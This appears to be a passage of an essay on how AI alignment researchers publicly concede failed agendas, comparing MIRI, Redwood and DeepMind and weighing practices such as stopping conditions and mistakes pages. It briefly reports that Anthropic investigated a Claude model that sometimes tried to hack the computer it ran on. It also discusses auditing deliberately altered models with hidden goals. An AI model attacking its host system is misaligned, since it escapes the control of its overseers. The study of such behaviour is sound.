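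The Google DeepMind team asked whether its new approach was really mechanistic interpretability, and answered, "We would say no, it is not." It also thought this was the wrong question, and didn't particularly care what people called the team. Its series of forum posts, *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, later appeared as *GDM Interp Progress Updates*. By then, the team had openly explained which ambition it was giving up and why.

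Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and had doubted the approach for years, thanked Nanda for the post and wrote, "Most people pivot quietly." He knows the field well, but he gave no figures, so this is only his impression. He also thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable, and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field and Nanda's former boss at Anthropic. The number of readers who disagreed surprised him.

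Seven months earlier, in May, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) had written in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that DeepMind was giving its work on mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. The team had then said this only about fundamental research on autoencoders. The broader description was closer to the truth by December, but when it was published it greatly exaggerated a limited concession, much as some readers had exaggerated MIRI's. Researchers who expect their concessions to be exaggerated have a reason to say nothing, or to qualify their statements so heavily that hardly anyone notices them.

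Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the abandoned goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he described as his personal opinion. He argued that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working on future AI systems. He also thought the ambitious approach was making progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen components, which together had over 1,500 channels. Gao's team could now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team had trained special models to be easy to interpret, and it is harder to find such simple explanations in existing models.

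A commenter replied that full understanding was unattainable because nobody could hold that much detail in their head, and asked why Gao called his goal ambitious rather than pragmatic if he would settle for less. The commenter still wanted people to pursue most of the research Gao described. Another commenter was pleased that OpenAI and DeepMind were trying complementary approaches. Kitcher's model of researchers divided between two methods supports this view. DeepMind could leave the ambitious approach without ending it because other teams were still working on it.

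In a comment on DeepMind's announcement, the researcher Richard Ngo wrote that everyone seemed to have given up on the kind of scientific breakthrough that might solve alignment. He thought older researchers at least knew what they had given up on, but worried that newcomers might never learn that the goal existed. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work. Ngo later agreed that "given up" was too sweeping.

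Criticism of the replacement agenda continued into 2026. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argued that interpretability has two standards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a measurable result. If researchers try to use both, he expects the second to take over. They would then do the extra work of looking inside models while competing with easier methods that don't, and only the work that beat those methods on measured results would survive. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the change of agenda but warns that the more a team optimises for a test task, the less the task may reflect what the team wants.

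Autoencoders are still in use. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used one to investigate why its model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on. This fits the DeepMind team's forecast that autoencoders would remain helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and it suggests that a technique can stay in use after some of its leading users publicly concede that it fell short.

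### Who could afford to concede

The three cases differ in several ways that might affect how hard it was to speak.

| | MIRI | Redwood | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fell short | Private research from 2017 | Injury classifier | Autoencoders, then complete reverse-engineering |
| Who spoke | Executive director | Project team | Research team and its leader |
| Time before conceding | A year after first reporting disappointment | Four and a half months after the first results | 11 months after announcing its autoencoder goals |
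| Funding | About $6.4 million received that year | Main funder's co-chief executive on the board | Part of a large company |
| What came next | No settled plan | The same method on simpler tasks | Pragmatic interpretability |

The times in the table don't show how long any team delayed a concession, because outsiders don't know when each team privately changed its mind. Every team may have spoken as soon as it was convinced. MIRI had no public test to settle whether its agenda had fallen short and took the longest, nearly four years from the start of the projects, but its research was also the most ambitious.

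None of the teams seems to have been short of money, so the cases can't show whether insecure funding makes people less candid. If Brandt's $400,000 grant were about to end, she would risk her own salary and her assistant's by being candid.

MIRI gave up its old agenda with only a list of possibilities for a new one, which counts against the idea that people need a new agenda before they can give up an old one. Turner had shard theory, and Dalrymple had a new agenda after Safeguarded AI. MIRI did have other theoretical work under way and enough money to spend a year looking for a new agenda, which may have served the same purpose as already having one.

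All three concessions came from teams. Soares admitted failure on behalf of himself and Yudkowsky, but MIRI continued under its own name, and neither of them had to look for a job as a result. DeepMind's researchers could apply their skills to other problems. A team's leaders may still find it hard to disappoint their colleagues, and some of the people who left MIRI had presumably not chosen the research.

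None of these teams gave up a framework that its leader had named and become known for. MIRI's private projects had no well-known label, adversarial training was an established method, and other groups had also developed sparse autoencoders. Nanda comes closest among them, because he was one of the best-known people in mechanistic interpretability when he said that its greatest ambition hadn't worked out, but he kept his position and continued to work on much of the same subject. Turner's concession fits the worry about named agendas more closely, although he too stayed in the field.

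The three organisations suffered little visible harm from admitting they had fallen short. Readers thanked all three, and later criticism was mostly about their research or new plans rather than their honesty. But outsiders can't see when a funder decides not to offer a grant or a student decides not to apply for a job. People who comment on a forum are also more likely to value candour than people who don't read it.

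A bigger problem is that authors who never conceded are missing from the comparison. Suppose 30 teams have failed agendas. For ten of them, admitting it would cost nothing, for another ten it would cost 10 per cent of their funding, and for the last ten it would cost half. The average cost is

(0 + 10 + 50) / 3 = 20 per cent.

If only the first ten teams concede that their agendas fell short, an observer who studies concessions will find that conceding did not hurt the teams. The other 20 teams may be right to expect a loss, but the observer won't see evidence of it because those teams don't concede.

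## Practices that make public revision cheaper

Authors who expect to lose half their funding by conceding will usually say nothing, so anyone who wants to hear from them has to make conceding easier. Writers on LessWrong and related sites have tried to do this with small habits, such as stating their confidence at the top of a post or keeping a public list of their errors. Some of these habits mainly ease the discomfort of giving up a view one has defended, while others limit the damage to the author's reputation. Hardly anyone has tested whether they lead to more concessions.

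### Saying "oops"

The community's norm of admitting mistakes in full comes largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky. His essay *The Importance of Saying "Oops"* (2007) describes how executives at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, reacted when one of their schemes failed. They regretted that such a good idea hadn't worked out and looked for a way to hide the loss. According to the summary in LessWrong's rerun of the essay, people whose theory turns out to be wrong should admit the whole mistake at once, because if they admit as little as possible to protect their pride, they improve only a little each time.

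Yudkowsky also disowned his own early work. In 2008 he wrote several posts about his former belief that a more intelligent AI would automatically be more moral. One of them, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, recounts how he gave up the belief piece by piece. He calls his earlier self Eliezer-2000, as if writing about somebody else. Salamon and Rayhawk describe a similar technique, which is to picture your life as something you have just inherited from another person. It appears in a list of possible ways to resist consistency pressure, which they offer for consideration without recommending any.

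This kind of distance makes revision psychologically easier for the researcher, but other people may still judge them by the disowned work. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel cited some of Yudkowsky's predictions from around 2000 as reasons to give his current estimates less weight.

Another idea on Salamon and Rayhawk's list is to think of yourself as someone who changes their opinions after conversation and reasoning. Consistency pressure then favours revision, because refusing to budge would be out of character. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, saw himself this way. In *Where do I most obviously still need to say "oops"?*, he wrote that he was pretty good at saying "oops", and did it so often that he had proposed an abbreviation for "Oops, fixed, thanks". He then asked readers which large mistakes he had missed. Yudkowsky had told him that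 failing to say "oops" was the most common error on LessWrong, which suggests that readers knew the norm but often didn't follow it.

The advice to concede everything at once suits a theory that has been proved wrong, but alignment agendas seldom are. Nadia Brandt's failed test should lower her confidence from 70 per cent to 37 per cent, so she would be overreacting if she said "oops" and declared ledger training worthless.

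### Before the work begins

Salamon and Rayhawk also list leaving yourself "social lines of retreat" by avoiding definite claims that would be embarrassing to take back, and telling people in advance that you often change your mind. Avoiding definite claims has a serious drawback for researchers, because nobody can tell when a vague claim has failed.

Stating a probability lets an author make a specific claim and still leave room to revise it. Alex Turner did this when he gave shard theory a 5 per cent chance of leading directly to a solution. Forecasters often score such statements by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so a lower score is better. If ledgers turn out not to expose hidden goals, Brandt's 70 per cent scores 0.7² = 0.49, while a colleague who said 95 per cent scores about 0.90. Readers who judge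 authors this way will blame them mostly for overconfidence. An author who gave low odds also has less of a public position to defend, so stating probabilities may reduce both the blame for being wrong and the pressure to stand by a claim.

A stopping condition is a result that an author says in advance would make them end the work. It probably matters mainly for its effect on the author. Without one, Brandt has to decide what counts as failure when she most wants an excuse to continue. It may also help her reputation, since she can present stopping as keeping a promise.

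The threshold needs some care. In the test of ledger training, auditors had to pick out 20 altered models from 40. If they guessed, they would get ten right on average. The chance that they would find at least k of the 20 by guessing is

Σ C(20, j)² / C(40, 20), summed from j = k to 20,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. For 15 models this is about 0.2 per cent, but for 12 it is 17 per cent. If Brandt had promised to stop only if auditors found fewer than 12, useless ledgers would have had a one-in-six chance of surviving. Several tests can also make a condition too lenient. If she would continue after a single success in any of six independent tests, and useless ledgers pass each one 10 per cent of the time, they have a 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47 per cent chance of surviving.

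A time limit is cruder but easier to stick to, because an author can report that the time has run out without deciding that the idea was bad. It also forces a decision about whether to continue, which might have led Dalrymple to consider cancelling ARIA's machine learning strand sooner.

Published stopping conditions seem to be rare in alignment research. The closest well-documented example comes from the study of consciousness.

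### When rival theorists agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing theories design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each theory. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea in the early 2000s. The Cogitate Consortium used it to compare two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, *Nature*, 2025).

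Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this process. Theorists from both sides registered predictions with neutral researchers, along with criteria for passing and failing. The integrated information theorists predicted that certain areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. The workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

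Neutral teams used one of three methods to record each of 256 people's brain activity as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Both theories passed some tests, but the teams found neither the lasting synchrony nor the second burst. Ferrante and colleagues describe these failed predictions as the most serious challenges to the two theories.

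The theorists' full replies appear in a longer version of the paper, *An adversarial collaboration to critically evaluate theories of consciousness*. Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi accepted that the results did not support their prediction about synchrony, but thought this was quite possibly because there were too few electrodes. They have a point, since only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist, wrote that the challenges to his theory "do not seem insurmountable". He suggested that participants had stopped thinking about each image before it vanished, so they never consciously noticed the change. He proposed a new test in which an object disappears behind a screen, to make its disappearance more interesting.

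None of the four gave up their theory. Kahneman had warned the team that the results wouldn't change anyone's mind, the philosopher Tim Bayne recalled in a Conversation article republished by ScienceAlert. Oscar Ferrante agreed on the podcast *Brain Inspired* (Middlebrooks, 2025), saying that people "rarely, if never, change their mind" and that one project wasn't enough to make them. The consortium declined to name a winner. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data.

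The agreement made it hard for the theorists to deny that particular predictions had failed, but they could still question the test afterwards. The design assumed that participants were conscious of each image for as long as it was on the screen, and Dehaene disputed this only after the results were known. Brandt could therefore list, before a test, the faults that would make her reject its result. For example, she might say that she would accept a failure unless the altered models turned out never to have learned their hidden goals.

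Some theorists also avoided the test. Hirschhorn told Middlebrooks that the project began with more than two theories, and that people who didn't think the experiments could test their theories were free to leave. Those who stayed often made predictions too vague to analyse, so the team had to ask them for details.

Koch did concede a bet in 2023. In 1998 he had wagered a case of wine with the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. They hadn't, and he paid. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* connects his concession with the results of the Cogitate study, which he and his colleagues explained away when they bore on his theory, integrated information theory. The bet had a deadline and only wine at stake, and he could lose it even if the theory was true. Dating a prediction may therefore make it easy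 to concede but do little to help researchers revise the theory behind it.

### At publication

An epistemic status note, like the one above the critique of Wentworth's agenda, can indicate how much reputation the author is willing to stake on a post, as well as how confident the author is. The explainer *Epistemic status*, posted on the EA Forum in 2022, includes reputation in the definition it borrows from Urban Dictionary. Such a note makes a later concession easier, because if Brandt has told readers that an idea is a rough guess, they shouldn't think much less of her when it fails.

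The pseudonymous essayist Gwern labels essays with one of eight levels, from "certain" through "possible" to "impossible", according to how likely the main ideas are to be right. An essay with a low rating may still be worth writing if the idea is interesting or the possible reward is large, so Gwern can pursue an idea in public without claiming to believe it. In *About This Website*, Gwern also describes experimenting with attaching long-term predictions to essays, so that the ideas can be tested over time. Gwern treats the essays as perpetual drafts and writes them mainly for a future self who has forgotten the subject. Thinking of a text as a draft probably makes it less painful to change.

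In his essay *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), written at Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser recommended that authors open with their main conclusions, show which considerations matter most to those conclusions, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. His own report on consciousness that year gives rough probabilities that several kinds of animal are conscious. If an author who follows this advice later withdraws a claim, readers can see which conclusions depended on it rather than guess how much of the report still holds.

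Status notes can also change how people argue. The programmer Chris Krycho wrote in *Epistemic Status* that he added them to his website because the need to seem confident leads to arguments in which "no one dares lose face". The EA Forum explainer suggests that commenters may criticise a tentative post more freely and more kindly. Both are reasonable guesses from people who like the practice.

### Afterwards

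Authors can put a dated update notice at the top of a text they no longer fully endorse, as Turner and Redwood did. *Cached Selves* received such a notice from one of its authors 12 years after it was posted. Adding a notice takes a few minutes and spares the author from writing a whole essay recanting the text. It also shows readers that the author found the problem, or at least accepted it.

Garfinkel's additions to his post about Yudkowsky are a longer example. After discussion in the comments, he listed what he would do differently and, separately, the views he stood by. He first said that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. Readers could see from the separate lists that he was giving up one claim and keeping others.

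A mistakes page lists an author's or organisation's errors in one public place. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has kept one since its early years. Its best-known entry describes how the founders promoted GiveWell on other people's websites without properly disclosing who they were. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has admitted on its page that it let itself become too closely associated with "earning to give", the idea of taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It listed this as an error even though it still thought the idea was right for some people. Researchers who name an agenda risk becoming too closely associated with it in the same way.

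A mistakes page mostly reduces the damage that admitting an error does to an organisation's reputation, because an admission that would look like a scandal on its own looks like routine maintenance in a list of 20. It may also make the organisation more willing to admit errors to itself, because hiding one would be inconsistent with its promise to list them.

In LessWrong's annual review, users nominate, review and vote on posts that are at least about a year old, and authors can review their own. Turner used the review to criticise his first long post on attainable utility preservation. An author who criticises an old post during a quarrel may seem to be giving in, but in the review such criticism is routine. The review covers only posts that people remember well enough to nominate, so it will probably miss mistaken posts that nobody reads.

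### The Loss-of-Confidence Project

In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney published a statement saying that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses", confident postures that she and her colleagues had reported could change people's hormones and behaviour. Members of a Facebook group for psychologists discussed her statement, and some decided to invite others to publish similar ones. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) describe the results in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*.

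They asked researchers for statements about their own studies that had reported a new finding. Each researcher had to have lost confidence in the main result, mostly because of problems with its theory or methods, and had to take responsibility for the errors. They turned away people whose only reason was that others had failed to replicate the work. They wanted cases that were embarrassing to admit, and hoped to make such admissions more normal. Those who sent statements became co-authors of the paper, so they got a publication for admitting their errors.

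The project's organisers received statements about six studies between December 2017 and July 2018, and seven more after they posted a draft of the paper and reopened the call. In seven of the 13 statements, authors described some form of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting those that give the desired result, often without realising that this is a problem. Christopher Chabris had tried several rules for discarding data from chess masters and kept an unusual one that fitted his hypothesis. Tal Yarkoni wrote that most of the conclusions of his 2005 paper were "absurd on their face". Benedict Jones and Lisa DeBruine had retracted a paper after a colleague who wanted to use their data in a workshop noticed a problem with the main analysis. The project's website had about 4,700 page views, and nearly all the public comment was favourable.

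Readers couldn't have discovered most of the p-hacking from the published articles. Alignment researchers also know things about their work that nobody else can see, such as how many prompts they tried before a demonstration worked.

Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44 per cent (about 139) had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but they had made this public in only 17 per cent of the cases they described (about 24). Those who had not made it public could give more than one reason. The table lists these reasons, each with a practice that might address it.

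| Reason for not saying so | Share | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Not sure enough | 68% | Stating a new probability instead of a verdict |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% | A notice that takes five minutes |
| It might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% | Agreeing beforehand how to report a failure |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% | An update notice or mistakes page |
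| Unsure how to communicate it | 25% | An example to copy |
| Worried how others would see it | 24% | A record of other people's admissions |

Fear for one's reputation ranked last among the reasons for staying silent. Some people may have been reluctant to admit to it, even anonymously, but judging by the figures, much of the silence probably has more ordinary causes. Most of these scientists doubted a finding without being convinced it was wrong, and they may have thought that only a firm retraction was worth publishing. Brandt, at 37 per cent, would be in a similar position.

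The sample was not representative, because the organisers advertised on social media and mailing lists, and people who had lost confidence in something were presumably more interested in answering. About 12 per cent of respondents, or 38 people, had cases that would have met the project's strict conditions. That is nearly three times the number of statements the project received in total, so a friendly invitation and the offer of a publication were not enough to persuade most of those who qualified.

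Rohrer and colleagues suggest that journals use a separate label, such as "voluntary withdrawal", when authors retract their own work, so that readers don't suspect fraud. They also suggest publishing articles in numbered versions. Above all, a correction should be easy to find from the original. In January 2018 a German weekly newspaper cited a finding without mentioning that its authors had since corrected it. The journalist published a correction within a month of learning this. A forum author can prevent this by editing one line of the original post to mention the correction.

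### How each practice can go wrong

Some status notes are jokes, such as "Divine revelation", one of the examples in the EA Forum explainer. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a long post estimating how much work remains, begins with "Epistemic status: We really need to know", which is a remark about the question rather than the author's confidence. The post gives rough estimates with wide ranges only further down, including a guess that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done. *Feature Idea: Epistemic Status* (Raemon, 2018) proposed adding a field for such notes to LessWrong, and one commenter supported the idea only if authors had to choose from a fixed list. A fixed list would stop the jokes, but it would also stop authors from explaining why they were unsure.

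A sincere note can end up protecting its author from criticism. If Brandt labels a post "rough thoughts", critics may leave it alone, and if it becomes influential anyway, she can point to the label whenever someone finds a mistake. The EA Forum explainer warns that readers often accept a post's conclusions despite the note, and that authors may believe they have done enough by writing one. It recommends repeating important doubts in the body. Readers can check whether an author is using a note this way by looking at later posts. If Brandt calls an idea a guess in March and builds on it as a fact in June, the note did not describe her real position.

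Small errors on a mistakes page can make large ones harder to notice. Correcting a date is painless, and it adds to the length of the list, which makes the page look more honest. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, avoids this by limiting his page to posts where he got something significantly wrong, leaving out spelling mistakes and failed predictions. An organisation could also list its most serious mistake first. Neither rule helps with a mistake the author hasn't recognised, or with an old plan that nobody remembers to retract, as some people believe happened with MIRI's plan to build Friendly AI.

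Making it cheap to retract a claim may also encourage careless ones. Devon Zuegel admits in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018) that she first used status notes as a hack to publish half-baked ideas she would otherwise have kept to herself. To see the effect, suppose an author has ten ideas whose chances of being right are 5 per cent, 15 per cent and so on up to 95 per cent. A correct claim earns 10 points of reputation, and retracting a wrong one costs 10. It pays to publish an idea if its chance of being right is above

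cost of retraction / (cost of retraction + gain from being right) = 10 / 20 = 50 per cent.

The author publishes five ideas, of which about 1.25 will be wrong on average. If a retraction loses the author only 2 points, the threshold falls to 2/12, or 17 per cent, and the author publishes eight ideas, of which about 3.2 will be wrong on average.

| Cost of a retraction | Ideas published | Right, on average | Wrong, on average |
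|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 points | 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Readers get about one more good idea and two more bad ones. This may be acceptable on a forum where people enjoy sorting ideas, but not in advice to a company about which safety method to use. Stating probabilities reduces the problem, because readers can see that the three additional ideas have only a 25, 35 and 45 per cent chance of being right. They can then forgive an author for being wrong about an idea given a 25 per cent chance, while still thinking less of one who was wrong about an idea given 95 per cent.

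### Measured and plausible effects

The best evidence for practices used before results are known is an experiment in Ebersole's dissertation, in which people who committed themselves to an evaluation of new studies before seeing the results updated their beliefs more. This supports agreeing beforehand on what a good test would be. The experiment didn't involve anyone's life's work, though, and the four Cogitate theorists, whose careers were at stake, kept their theories after doing much the same thing. Nobody knows whether their agreement led them to concede more, because no comparable theorists worked without one.

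Surveys of scientists and the public have found that people think better of a researcher who accepts a failure than of one who disputes it. Update notices and mistakes pages could plausibly protect a researcher's reputation for the same reason, but the surveys didn't test either practice. Claims that status notes, annual reviews and the "oops" norm make concessions more likely are based on the experience of people who use them.

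LessWrong could test one of these claims fairly cheaply. It could divide authors at random into two groups, and ask one group once a year whether they still endorse their most-read old post, with a box for adding a notice. Suppose 5 per cent of authors would add a critical notice without being asked, and 15 per cent would do so when asked. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the test would need

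7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.1² ≈ 137

authors in each group. Several hundred researchers had already written for the Alignment Forum by 2021, so unlike a study of careers after concessions, this one is within reach. Specialists who didn't know which group an author was in should also rate how important each admitted mistake was, in case the question produced only corrected dates.

### A model concession

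If Brandt wanted to revise her claim after the failed test, she could put the following note at the top of all fourteen posts.

> Update, 1 December 2026. I was wrong to write, without qualification, in posts 3, 8 and 11 that ledgers expose a model's hidden goals. The evidence doesn't support it. Another group hid goals in 20 of 40 models, and auditors who read the ledgers were no better at finding those models than auditors who didn't. I have gone through the group's methods and think the test was fair. I advise against relying on ledgers to check a model you plan to use. Before the test I gave the claim a 70 per cent chance of being true, and I now give it 37 per cent. Post 5, on how to train a model to keep a ledger, isn't affected, and the code still works. The claim was mine. My assistant built what I asked for and doubted post 8 before I published it. I will arrange one more test of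 the same kind by 30 June 2027, and I'll accept the result unless we find that the altered models didn't learn their hidden goals. If auditors with ledgers find fewer than 15 of the 20, I will stop working on ledger training, under any name, and say so here.

Brandt begins by quoting her original claim so that readers comparing her old and new posts can see what she has dropped. She concedes more than a detail, as Yudkowsky advised, but no more than the test justifies. She puts the warning about using ledgers before anything about her own beliefs because it matters most to readers who might act on the posts. She clears her assistant of blame because junior researchers have often suffered badly after a team's retraction.

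The 15 of 20 is the threshold that guessing would reach only about once in 500 attempts. If the second test fails as well, and she again expected success 80 per cent of the time if the claim was true and 20 per cent if it was false, her confidence should fall to

(0.37 × 0.2) / (0.37 × 0.2 + 0.63 × 0.8) ≈ 13 per cent.

She might reasonably want to continue even then, if no one had a better idea. But she would have to break a dated public promise to do so, and the pressure to be consistent, which usually pushes researchers to continue, would push her to stop.

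The note doesn't protect her grant. Her funder could protect it by promising, before the second test, to pay her and her assistant for six months after the test, regardless of what the auditors find.
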